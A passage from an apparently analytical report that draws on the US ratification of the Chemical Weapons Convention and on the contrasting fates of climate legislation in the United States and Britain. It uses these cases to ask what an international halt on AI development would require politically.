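| Provision | The worry it addressed |
|---|---|
| Members declare their weapons and relevant factories | Nobody knows what a rival is giving up |
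| Inspectors routinely visit declared sites | A rival keeps weapons it promised to destroy |
| A member can demand a challenge inspection elsewhere | A rival leaves a secret plant out of its declaration |
| Members destroy weapons and production plants within ten years | A rival agrees to disarm but never gets round to it |
| Members restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside | A country gains by refusing to join |

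An international halt on AI would have to address much the same worries by different technical means.

The inspection rules also had to protect the secrets of the country being inspected. Chemical companies did not want competitors to learn their processes, and defence ministries did not want foreigners inside their missile factories. The treaty therefore controls how inspectors collect and analyse samples and how they handle confidential information. Stricter secrecy would have reassured companies but made cheating easier, so the negotiators compromised.

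*Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes automatic trade penalties, due to begin in May 2000, that would cut off countries outside the treaty from commercial chemicals with military uses. These penalties gave exporters in every country with a large chemical industry a reason to want their government to join.

Two less prominent rules mattered a great deal in Washington. One prohibits reservations to the treaty's articles, so no country can join and then exempt itself from challenge inspections, as many had joined the Geneva Protocol while reserving the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Several senators resented losing their usual power to attach reservations. *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship*, a 1996 report, explains the other rule, under which the treaty would take effect 180 days after any 65 countries had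 ratified it. Neither the United States nor Russia could therefore delay the treaty by not ratifying it.

### Why the chemical industry wanted a ban

The same report describes "unprecedented cooperation" between the chemical industry and governments. Chemical companies faced extra paperwork and foreign inspectors, but the treaty did not ban their ordinary products. The gene therapy associations that opposed heritable editing were in a similar position, whereas a halt would stop AI companies from developing their main product.

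The chemical industry got involved early enough to influence the rules. In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant to find a procedure that would satisfy governments without seriously disrupting business. The Soviet Union and other countries later ran their own trials. American companies also helped the government design and test the reporting forms. Company officials could therefore answer from experience when senators later asked what the treaty would cost.

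Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to lobby for ratification. If the United States stayed out of the treaty, the trade penalties would fall on American exporters. The Chemical Manufacturers Association led a coalition that included makers of drugs and pesticides, and its lobbyists told senators that the inspections were acceptable and would not expose trade secrets.

Opponents of the treaty claimed to be protecting business, which was hard to argue while the chemical industry was lobbying for the treaty. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, gave colleagues reams of forms that he said companies would have to complete. Lobbyists showed them the real forms, which were short. Critics also cited the National Federation of Independent Business, which represented more than 600,000 small firms, but its spokesman replied that it did not oppose the treaty and that its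 members "are not going to be impacted".

### The vote that was called off

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993, and few people expected trouble. Congress had ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in 1985, and the army had begun destroying it in 1991, so the treaty would mainly oblige other countries to do the same. The Reagan and Bush administrations had negotiated it, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies supported it. Smithson called it a "no-brainer" in her part of the account by Krepon and colleagues. She and Parachini had worked for ratification, which may explain some of their impatience with the treaty's opponents, but they criticize the Clinton administration nearly as much.

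The administration made little effort to get the treaty ratified while Democrats still controlled the Senate. Republicans won control in the 1994 elections, and Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, where he could keep the treaty from reaching the full Senate. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing a dozen people and injuring more than 5,000. It was a clear focusing event, and a finished treaty was already before the Senate. Clinton did not use the attack to press for a vote, and the treaty stayed in committee.

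Supporters in the Senate eventually got the treaty out of committee themselves. In December 1995 John Kerry, a Democrat, won a promise that the committee would release it by the end of April 1996, as part of a deal over a State Department bill. Richard Lugar, a Republican who specialised in treaties, then assembled a committee majority that outvoted Helms 13 to 5. The Senate agreed to vote on the treaty by 14 September 1996.

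Opponents made better use of that summer. The Center for Security Policy, a conservative think tank, sent Republican staff many faxes calling the treaty "fatally flawed". On 9 September Caspar Weinberger, a former defense secretary, brought senators a list of more than 50 former Reagan and Bush officials who opposed ratification. The White House sent the director of its arms control agency to argue for ratification, although supporters had hoped for cabinet members. Two days later Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against the treaty.

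The White House asked to withdraw the treaty on the day of the scheduled vote, as Helms later reminded the Senate, according to the Congressional Record. The election had made the treaty harder to pass. Republican leaders did not want to give Clinton a victory, and his advisers saw no reason to risk a fight over a little-known treaty when they expected domestic issues to decide the election.

### A deadline that Washington could not move

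On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th country to ratify the treaty, which meant that it would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States ratified.

The September deadline had failed because Washington had set it and could abandon it, but nobody there could cancel the April one. If the Senate did nothing, American exporters would face penalties under a treaty their own government had championed, and the country would be outside it alongside Libya and North Korea. Krepon thinks that only this "unalterable deadline" focused the White House's attention and moved the Senate to act. Clinton asked for ratification in his State of the Union address in February, and the new secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, went to North Carolina to seek Helms's support.

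The deadline also raised the price of a vote. A new Congress had met in January, so the treaty was back in the committee. In March Helms announced that unless the administration made the changes he wanted, it "will not leave my committee". Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, could have overruled him but was in no hurry to do so. Both men knew that Clinton would pay more as the date approached. The White House had offered 12 conditions in January to clarify how the United States understood its obligations. By the end there were 28, covering matters such as search warrants for challenge inspections and stronger defences against gas. Clinton also made concessions on other subjects:

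- He agreed to reorganise the foreign policy agencies, which Helms had wanted for years. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the US Information Agency would become part of the State Department.
- He agreed to submit changes to two other arms treaties for the Senate's approval, as Lott had asked.
- He gave Helms's committee a say in how the country would pay its debts to the United Nations.

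Clinton denied that these were part of a bargain. His national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told reporters, "If I were sitting where you were, I wouldn't believe it." John Holum, who ran the arms control agency, summed up Helms's offer as "I'll let you have the golden egg if you'll let me kill the goose". Government Executive's *Foreign Affairs Shuffle Advances* (1997) reported that many people saw the reorganisation as a concession to win Helms's support.

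Most of the 28 conditions did little harm, and some clarified the treaty. But one barred inspectors from taking samples out of the United States for analysis. Krepon expected China, Russia and Iran to copy it, which would make cheating harder to detect. The condition came more from White House staff, who had offered it in advance, than from Republican demands.

On 17 April the Senate agreed unanimously to vote on the treaty by the 24th. That day it also passed, by 53 to 44, a Republican bill against chemical and biological weapons that applied only within the United States. Senators who planned to vote against the treaty could now cite the bill as evidence that they wanted to act against poison gas. Under the agreement, the Senate took the treaty out of Helms's committee on 23 April and began debating it (Congressional Record, 1997).

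Dole changed sides the same day, saying the conditions had met his main concerns. Clinton then promised Lott in a letter that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other countries abused its provisions on sharing chemical technology. Lott announced that the United States would be "marginally better off" in the treaty. The Senate rejected five amendments that would have wrecked the treaty, by votes of between 56–44 and 71–29. Late on 24 April it approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. All 45 Democrats voted in favour, as did 29 of the 55 Republicans.

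The deadline put the treaty on the decision agenda, but two days before the vote, supporters were sure of only 56 senators. Smithson gives most of the credit for its approval to Lugar, who had spent months answering colleagues' questions, and to his fellow Republican John McCain. She also found that undecided senators were listening closely to the chemical industry and to retired military commanders.

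Public opinion seems to have mattered less. In a February poll of 1,000 adults, 84% supported the treaty. In April the treaty's opponents published their own poll, which found Americans against it. This suggests that many people had no firm view and were responding to how the pollster described the treaty. A campaign by supporters helped to produce 171 newspaper editorials in favour, compared with 17 against. This support probably made it safer for senators to vote yes. But the treaty, though popular, had waited more than three years for a vote because few voters would have punished a senator for ignoring it.

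Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, drew lessons from the CWC's ratification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate went on to reject in 1999. Unlike with the CWC, other countries could not start the countdown to the test ban's entry into force on their own, because that treaty cannot take effect until the United States ratifies it. The comparison is rough, since the United States also still relied on nuclear weapons but was already scrapping its chemical ones.

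### A weak weapon or a forbidden one

As with heritable editing, governments may have been willing to ban chemical weapons because they did not much want them. The American military mostly did not want them either. According to the Congressional Record, one senator said the Defense Department considered them "overrated", saw "scant military advantage" in keeping them and did not need them for deterrence. Every living chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from the previous 20 years supported ratification. If so, the treaty is little evidence of whether governments would ever give up something they valued, as a halt on AI would require.

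The political scientist Richard Price offers a different explanation. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) asks why chemical weapons acquired a moral stigma when so many other new weapons did not. He argues that the stigma was not inevitable and grew out of how people came to understand these weapons over time. Some people once argued that gas was more humane than bayonets and shells, as Price recalls in BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, but nobody argues that now. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald add that fear of retaliation cannot by itself explain why armies so rarely used chemical weapons, and that a norm against them has to be part of the explanation.

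Price relies especially on the behaviour of governments that break the rule. Iraq refused to admit that it had gassed Iranians even as the proof accumulated. A government that thought of gas as an ordinary weapon would have had less reason to lie. But denial is easy, and Iraq may simply have wanted to avoid sanctions. Iraq also presumably expected some military benefit from using gas, which counts against the claim that the weapon was useless.

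The ratification fight is better evidence that the norm had some political force. McCain said that Lott did not want Senate Republicans "labeled as the group that's in favor of chemical weapons". None of the treaty's opponents asked the United States to start making nerve gas again, and they felt the need to pass an anti-chemical-weapons bill of their own. The stigma made opposition embarrassing, but 26 senators still voted against the treaty.

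Neither the norm nor low military value is enough alone to explain the ban. The norm was already in place in 1925, but a ban on possession took nearly 70 more years, so the norm cannot explain the timing. Low military value explains it better, because in the 1980s and early 1990s the superpowers stopped needing the weapons, or decided that they no longer did. But many mediocre weapons remain legal, and governments did not build an international inspectorate to get rid of them. The two explanations also overlap, because an army that expects worldwide condemnation for using a weapon will train with it and plan around it less, which makes the weapon less useful to that army.

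Supporters of a halt on AI could perhaps build a similar stigma over decades, but they would find it much harder to persuade generals and finance ministers that advanced AI is overrated.

### Destruction and violations

On 7 July 2023 workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon in the American stockpile, which had once held more than 29,000 metric tons of poison gas. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspectorate, it was also the last weapon in any stockpile that a member had declared (OPCW (2023)). The original ten-year deadline had passed in 2007, but the work continued for another 16 years, long after most people had stopped paying attention. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei (2023)) notes that Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside the treaty.

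Governments have also broken the ban. In 2013 Syria saw the first large-scale chemical attack in 25 years, and the Syrian government joined the treaty soon afterwards. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, was too hopeful in arguing that the outcry and the denials from both sides had strengthened the norm. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* points out that the threatened military strikes did not follow, that the UN Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame, and that prosecutions looked unlikely. Syrian forces used chemical weapons again in 2018, within weeks of the attempt to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in the English town of Salisbury. The Conversation's *How chemical weapons became taboo and why they still are* describes a swift and forceful international response to both attacks.

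Syria had also kept undeclared weapons. In August 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from a hidden stock, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The month before, the inspectorate had restored the country's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported. Assad's government had kept the bombs despite years of membership, but its successors cooperated with the inspectors, who still had the staff and legal authority to complete their work.

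## Climate policy: stalled in the United States, enacted in Britain

Most armies could do without chemical weapons by the time governments banned them. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy when scientists began warning governments about climate change, and nearly every voter and company used them. British and American politicians heard much the same scientific advice. Parliament set legal limits on Britain's greenhouse gas emissions in 2008, while the US Congress debated limits for two decades without enacting any.

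The main proposals in both countries capped emissions and lowered the cap over several decades, which is closer to a slowdown than to a halt. Neither country seriously considered an outright ban on fossil fuels. The proposals limited emissions from chimneys and exhaust pipes rather than extraction, so a mine could keep producing coal if it had customers abroad or if power stations began capturing their carbon.

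### The Senate sets a condition

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. The testimony made front-page news and pushed climate change up the public agenda. The issue was also on the governmental agenda, because senators had arranged the hearing.

Deciding on a policy was much harder than discussing one. In 1997 governments were preparing to negotiate a treaty in Kyoto that would limit emissions from industrialised countries only. That July, Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, asked the Senate to oppose any such treaty unless developing countries accepted limits over the same period. Their resolution, which also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, passed by 95 votes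 to 0.

The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it for a vote.

The senators' concern was reasonable, because warming depends on the world's total emissions and a factory that moved to a country without limits could pollute as much as before. China, which the protocol did not limit, later became the largest emitter. But the condition also suited senators who wanted no limits at all, because the poorer countries did not intend to meet it. Senators who favoured action and senators who opposed action both voted for the resolution, so the unanimous result is poor evidence of what individual members wanted. American politicians now make a similar demand about China and AI.

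### Cap and trade reaches a vote

By the 2000s most American climate proposals used a system called cap and trade. Suppose two power stations each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the government wants a total of 160. It gives each station 80 allowances, one per tonne. The first station can cut its emissions for $10 a tonne and the second for $50. The first therefore cuts 40 tonnes and sells its 20 spare allowances to the second, which continues to emit 100 tonnes. The reduction costs $400, compared with $1,200 if each station had cut 20 tonnes.

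The government issues fewer allowances over time. It also decides who gets them free, so legislators can offer something valuable to an industry that might otherwise oppose the policy.

Congress had already tried the idea on the pollution that causes acid rain. A 1990 law, supported by the Republican president George H. W. Bush, cut that pollution by more than expected and at a lower cost. In Kingdon's terms, supporters of climate limits had a workable proposal that had succeeded before and had once had Republican support. The votes on emissions limits below come from *Naming the Problem* (2013), a study by the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol of why the proposal failed.

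| Date | Measure | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Byrd–Hagel resolution, Senate | 95 | 0 | Adopted, not binding |
| October 2003 | Climate Stewardship Act, Senate | 43 | 55 | Rejected |
| 2005 | Climate Stewardship and Innovation Act, Senate | 38 | 60 | Rejected |
| 2008 | Climate Security Act, Senate | 48 | 36 | Short of the 60 votes needed |
| June 2009 | Waxman–Markey bill, House | 219 | 212 | Passed |
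| July 2010 | Compromise bills, Senate | – | – | Abandoned without a vote |

The Senate needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most bills, so a minority can block a bill by prolonging debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. After the 2008 vote, supporters said that at least six absent senators would have joined them if the bill had been close to passing, but six more votes would have given them only 54.

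Supporters of climate legislation were still optimistic. Both 2008 presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, had backed some form of cap and trade, and McCain had sponsored two earlier bills. More than two dozen company heads had joined the leaders of large environmental groups in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which published a detailed plan for legislation in January 2009.

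In June 2009 the House passed a bill to limit emissions, sponsored by the Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. It would have failed if four more supporters had voted against it. Supporters spent the next year seeking a version that could win 60 votes in the Senate, but no Republican senator would support any version. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010. Limits on emissions had reached the decision agenda and passed one chamber, the furthest they have ever got in Congress.

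### What stood in the way

Most of the benefits of lower emissions would have gone to people in other countries and later decades. The costs would have arrived sooner and fallen hardest on oil companies, coal miners and households whose electricity came from coal. Legislators from states that depended on fossil fuels voted against limits on emissions, whatever their party. Ten Democrats from those states opposed the 2003 bill, and everyone involved in 2009 knew that a group of Democrats would oppose the next one.

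Opponents described these costs vividly in advertisements that called the policy "cap and tax" and claimed that a family would pay up to $3,100 a year more for energy. Supporters' advertisements promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" but didn't explain how the bill would help anyone in particular. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

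The opposition had also been organising for a long time. Skocpol cites a study by Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman of 141 books, published between 1972 and 2005, that disputed environmental problems. Conservative think tanks had sponsored 130 of them or had ties to their authors. The number of books rose sharply in the 1990s, as Republicans in Congress turned against environmental laws. This timing does not prove that the books changed any votes, and few legislators can have read many of them. Skocpol treats them as a sign of a larger campaign, which also supplied television guests, newspaper articles and briefings for congressional staff. The sociologist Robert Brulle estimated that this campaign spent less than environmental groups did. But the campaign spent its money on influencing politics and public opinion, while environmental groups spent much of theirs on developing solutions.

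The parties in Congress also moved apart. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way. The average Democrat scored 29 points more than the average Republican in 1990, 63.5 points more in 2000 and 73.5 points more in 2010. Part of the increase may come from the league's choice of which votes to count, since it included more climate votes over time. Ordinary voters divided much less. When Gallup asked whether the country spent too little on protecting the environment, the gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed between 10 and 15 points from the mid-1990s to 2006.

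Republican legislators had more to fear from their own side than from the average voter. In the summer of 2009, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democrats about the climate bill and health reform at public meetings. Republicans who compromised could expect wealthy conservative donors to back a challenger in their next primary. By 2010 even McCain had stopped helping with climate legislation.

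In April 2010 a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which hurt the climate bill the Senate was discussing, even though such an accident might have strengthened the case for using less oil. The bill's supporters were trying to win over senators from oil states by offering them concessions, and the explosion made those concessions much harder to arrange. A focusing event can damage a proposal that depends on a bargain with the industry responsible.

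### Would a broader movement have succeeded?

Skocpol blames a strategy of bargaining among elites. USCAP's members negotiated the details in private and expected the companies to bring in Republican votes. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), Skocpol told a symposium on the report that the partnership had focused on deals in Congress instead of energising its political base.

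The bargain was also uneven. A company could help write the bill through USCAP, obtain free allowances for its industry, and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had no such fallback and had staked their reputations on reaching an agreement, so they kept making concessions. An AI company could likewise endorse a slowdown in public while its trade association fought the bill that would impose one.

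Skocpol's main evidence is a comparison with health reform, which the same Congress passed in March 2010. Health campaigners had built Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups with partners in dozens of states. The coalition cost about $47 million over two years. Climate campaigners spent more, but mostly on advertising and expert staff. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which put both bills in danger. Local health groups pressed nervous Democrats to pass the health bill, but climate campaigners had no comparable network to press them on theirs.

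Many environmentalists blamed the recession instead, but Skocpol replies that the House passed the climate bill during the worst of it and that health reform still became law. The recession therefore did not make legislation impossible, though it surely made warnings about jobs and energy costs more effective.

Others thought Obama should have put climate before health care, or led the fight in the Senate. But he and his staff had helped find the last votes in the House. When campaigners asked for more, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them "to get me some Republicans". It is hard to see which Republican senators a more determined president would have persuaded.

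The rival explanation that most challenges Skocpol's account is that the climate bill could never have won enough votes. Health reform had been a Democratic goal for decades, and it passed the Senate in December 2009 with all 60 members of the party's caucus and no Republicans. Climate supporters could not unite the Democrats, so they needed Republican votes just as Republicans were becoming unwilling to compromise. Skocpol accepts that Senate rules and regional interests make the failure unsurprising. A larger movement might have won over a few Democrats from the Midwest, but it would have struggled in West Virginia. Skocpol's account is stronger on why supporters misjudged the Republicans and had nothing to fall back on when the deal collapsed.

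Skocpol's remedy was to change who gained from the policy. Under her plan, as outlined in The Society Pages, the government would limit emissions and pay every American a regular "green dividend". Unions, churches, nurses' associations and other groups outside the environmental movement would campaign for it. One of the late Senate bills had included a dividend, but it had no organised support. Nobody knows whether the payments would have been large or visible enough to compete with a warning about a $3,100 bill.

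The climate campaigner Bill McKibben raised a different objection in Grist's *Beyond baby steps: Analyzing the cap-and-trade flop*. He argued that a compromise is worth less when the problem has a deadline. A partial health reform still helps some patients, but a low carbon price might do too little to prevent dangerous warming.

### Subsidies replace limits

When Democrats next had a chance to legislate, they avoided setting a ceiling on emissions. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 instead offered tax credits to people who bought electric cars and to companies that built wind farms, solar plants and other sources of clean energy.

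The Senate's rules help explain this choice. Under a procedure called reconciliation, a bill about taxes and spending can pass by a simple majority. Tax credits qualify, while a direct limit on emissions probably would not. The act passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie and every Republican opposed. Subsidies also reverse the politics, because the cost is spread across taxpayers while particular companies and workers gain.

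That should have made the credits hard to remove, and Republican districts received many of the new factories. But Republicans cut the act using the same procedure Democrats had used to pass it. Their tax law passed the Senate in July 2025, again by 51 votes to 50. It ended the credits for buying electric cars that September and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects, but spared some support for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture.

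Meanwhile, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set federal limits on emissions under the Clean Air Act, which Congress had passed in 1970 to deal with ordinary air pollution. In 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limits on emissions from vehicles. The EPA could therefore act without a new law from Congress, but whether it did so depended on who ran the agency.

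President Trump, who has compared warnings about AI with warnings about global warming, appointed an administrator who set out to undo these rules. On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and the greenhouse gas standards for new vehicles. The change took effect on 20 April, according to Jones's *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules* (2026). On 14 September the agency also repealed most of the 2024 standards for power stations, including those that relied on carbon capture, and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA fact sheet, 2026). It argued that Congress had never given it authority to regulate power stations to address global climate change.

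The agency estimated that the power station repeal would save up to $310 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the extra air pollution from the vehicle and power station repeals would cause about $780 billion in harm, not counting damage to the climate. Lutz and Lawrence (2026) reported in *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* that the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned electricity companies, supported dropping the carbon capture standards.

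The reversal may not be final. Massachusetts, California and other states have challenged the decision on the endangerment finding, and opponents are also contesting the power station repeal. Both cases were still pending on 19 November, according to Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026). For now, though, the United States has lost most of its federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power stations, and part of the subsidy programme that was meant to make up for the lack of a law.

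### How British parties came to compete

British climate policy was also weak until 2006. The Labour government had promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2010 and was going to miss the target. The Treasury and the trade department, which controlled the issue, preferred to rely on Europe's carbon market and otherwise interfere as little as possible. One adviser later described departments asking "how little can we get away with".

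Carter and Jacobs wanted to explain why this changed so quickly. They interviewed ministers, advisers, senior officials and campaigners, and studied government documents from 2006 to 2010. Jacobs had advised Gordon Brown, Labour's chancellor and later prime minister, throughout that period. This gave them unusually good access, but may have led them to give Labour ministers too much credit.

Britain adopted its emissions limits without a disaster, after several developments made the problem more urgent. New research suggested that climate change would be more severe than scientists had thought, and British emissions had stopped falling. Tony Blair, the prime minister, made climate a theme of the 2005 G8 summit in Scotland. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* followed in September 2006, and a month later the economist Nicholas Stern published a government review of the costs of climate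 change. Carter and Jacobs call the summit, the film and the review focusing events, and Kingdon might have done the same. They would not meet Birkland's stricter definition, because none of them harmed anyone and politicians had planned two of the three.

The proposal came from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. In May 2005 it began the Big Ask, a campaign for a law with binding targets for annual cuts in emissions. The demand was simple enough for MPs to support or refuse, and by the end of September 2006 the group had persuaded 412 of them to sign a motion in favour.

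The Conservatives then gave Labour a reason to hurry. David Cameron became their leader in December 2005 and used the environment to make the party seem more modern. On 1 September 2006 he endorsed the Big Ask, which the Liberal Democrats already supported. David Miliband, the new environment secretary, said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". He announced a climate bill within six weeks of Cameron's endorsement. Miliband's more sceptical cabinet colleagues were easier to persuade now that the opposition could not attack the policy.

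Everyone Carter and Jacobs interviewed described Cameron's influence as critical. That finding is more convincing because one of the researchers had worked for Cameron's political opponents.

Ministers also helped create the pressure they faced. In December 2005 Brown invited environmental leaders to Downing Street and encouraged them to organise a mass campaign, so that the government could justify doing more. Blair encouraged a group of business leaders to write a public letter demanding tougher targets, then received it in July 2006. Some of these executives saw a chance to profit from energy efficiency and green technology. Others expected regulation anyway and thought they could influence it more by supporting it.

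### A new argument and new institutions

The Stern review changed the policy image of global warming, which most people had treated as an environmental issue that governments had to weigh against economic growth. Stern estimated that unchecked warming would cost the world between 5% and 20% of its output each year, while preventing it would cost about 1%. Ministers and business groups could now defend limits as good economics. After the 2008 financial crisis, when many governments might have postponed such a policy, Labour presented its "low carbon economy" as a source of jobs.

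American campaigners also talked about green jobs and had much less success. An economic argument probably works better when the main opposition party is not attacking it.

Power over the issue moved too. Carter and Jacobs identify four changes of venue, each of which weakened the Treasury and the trade department.

- In September 2006 Miliband created an Office of Climate Change with staff from all the main departments concerned, and gave it the job of preparing the bill.
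- In March 2007 European leaders agreed on targets for 2020 that required Britain to get 15% of its energy from renewable sources. One former official thought this "probably physically unachievable in the timescale".
- In October 2008 Brown combined energy and climate policy in one new department under Ed Miliband, David's brother.
- The Climate Change Act, passed that autumn, set up an independent committee to recommend limits. Its advice was not binding, but ministers found it embarrassing to do less than it recommended.

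The new energy department soon had to decide on Kingsnorth in Kent, where E.ON wanted to build Britain's first new coal-fired power station in three decades. The business secretary had been ready to approve it, but campaigners, Conservatives and Liberal Democrats objected. In April 2009 Ed Miliband announced that no company could build a new coal plant unless it captured at least part of its carbon, and promised public money for up to four demonstration projects. No other British climate policy came as close to a government halt. Companies had yet to demonstrate carbon capture, so the condition immediately stopped ordinary new coal plants. The energy industry accepted it, partly because customers would pay for the demonstrations through their bills.

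The government's own plans show how far policy moved in about three years. The figures come from Carter and Jacobs.

| | Programme of March 2006 | Plan of July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | 20% less carbon dioxide by 2010, now only an "aspiration" | At least 34% less greenhouse gas by 2020 and 80% less by 2050, both in law |
| Expected cut from new measures | 2–3 million tonnes a year | More than 9 million tonnes a year |
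| Renewable energy | 10% of electricity by 2010, which the government expected to miss | 15% of all energy by 2020, including about 30% of electricity |
| Coal | £35 million to develop carbon capture | No new plants without at least partial carbon capture |
| New homes | Minimum efficiency standards | Zero carbon by 2016 |

All the targets are relative to 1990 emissions. The table shows ambition rather than results, because the expected cuts were forecasts and a later government could drop a policy. For example, a Conservative government abandoned the zero-carbon rule for new homes in 2015, before it took effect.

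### What the British case adds to the models

The British window stayed open from 2006 until at least the 2010 election, far longer than those in Kingdon's examples. Most studies of punctuated equilibrium also describe bursts of change lasting no more than a year, so Carter and Jacobs propose that both models should allow for long windows. The Act itself helped keep the window open, because it required the government to set a "carbon budget", a limit on total emissions, for every five-year period, and ministers then needed new policies to stay within it.

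Carter and Jacobs would also give political parties a larger role in both models, which come from the United States and concentrate on interest groups, experts and individual entrepreneurs. In Britain the parties had long shared what Carter and Jacobs call a passive consensus, in which none did much about climate and none attacked the others for inaction. Cameron turned this into a "competitive consensus", in which each party tried to appear greener than its rivals. A new policy then brought demands for more instead of a backlash. Carter and Jacobs also want the models to recognise ministers as policy entrepreneurs, especially when an issue becomes part of a politician's public identity.

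There is good evidence that policy windows can stay open for a long time, although a single case cannot show how common this is. Party competition is harder to generalize from, because it can just as easily lead parties to oppose a policy. Carter and Jacobs mention Denmark, where climate became a dispute between left and right, and Belgium, where an earlier study found that parties blocked reform after a scandal. The British parties competed to do more on climate because their leaders each saw an advantage in it. Campaigners for an AI halt could hope for the same, but they would need an opposition leader who wanted to look more cautious than the government, and a government that feared being outdone.

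### Why American attention was not enough

Public concern does not explain the difference between the two countries. Between mid-2007 and mid-2010, only 5–10% of people in Britain named the environment among the country's most important issues. British parties were responding to campaigners and to concerns about their own image. Americans had watched the same film, read about the same scientific reports and shown growing concern in polls. Their attention to climate change returned several times after 1988, more often than a single issue-attention cycle would suggest.

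In the United States, growing public support for climate action in 2006 and 2007 also led opponents to increase their efforts to raise doubts, and Skocpol finds that those efforts were working before the recession began. The positive feedback that Baumgartner and Jones describe helps challengers only if most of the newcomers to a dispute take their side. Most did in Britain, but in the United States many of the newcomers were Tea Party activists who opposed climate legislation.

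Climate legislation also needed agreement from more people in the United States than in Britain. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its own bills, so once the cabinet had decided, the law was nearly certain. American supporters needed a majority of the House, 60 senators and the president at the same time. Each state has two senators, however few people live there, so coal and oil states have more influence than their populations alone would give them. Extra attention to climate change in California or New York could not win the vote of a senator from Wyoming.

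Britain also had less to lose from a climate law. Its coal industry had already shrunk to a fraction of its former size, and power companies had switched to gas in the 1990s for commercial reasons, which cut emissions before the government had tried very hard to. Carter and Jacobs say little about this, but it may have mattered as much as Cameron did. If Britain had still employed hundreds of thousands of miners in 2006, Labour would have found a climate law much harder to support.

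### The British consensus breaks down

Carter and Jacobs thought the window had finally closed in 2012–13, when Conservative MPs and newspapers that doubted the case for climate policy persuaded the government to favour gas. But the law stayed in force, and in 2019 a Conservative government strengthened the law's 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero, meaning the country would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emitted. In 2021 the emissions limit for the mid-2030s was so uncontroversial that the Commons sent it to a small committee instead of holding a full debate, according to ECIU's *Analysis*.

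The agreement between the parties did not last much longer. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won a majority (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). Reform UK, a right-wing party that Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) describes as a major force in British politics, also campaigns against net zero. Researchers have concluded that the cross-party consensus has "largely collapsed", according to the University of Manchester's *Abandoning net zero could backfire on Labour, new research warns*.

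Competition between parties now gives Labour reasons both to weaken its climate policy and to keep it. According to the same research, if Labour weakened the policy to attract Reform voters, it could lose other voters to the Greens. The research also finds that most Reform voters do not necessarily oppose climate action, so Reform's leaders may be further from the consensus than its supporters are, as Republican legislators were in the 1990s.

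The Act still works. In June 2026 Ed Miliband (2026), by then energy secretary, proposed an emissions limit for 2038 to 2042 about 87% below the 1990 level. According to Westminster Brief, the government defended it on grounds of economic growth and national security. Both houses of Parliament must approve each carbon budget, and the Commons approved this one on 24 June by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Holder's *'A decisive moment'* (2026) reports that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens backed the limit, while the Conservatives and Reform opposed it. On 23 June the House of Lords had voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement regretting the order's effect on energy prices and industry. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) lists that vote as a government defeat, but the statement did not block the order.

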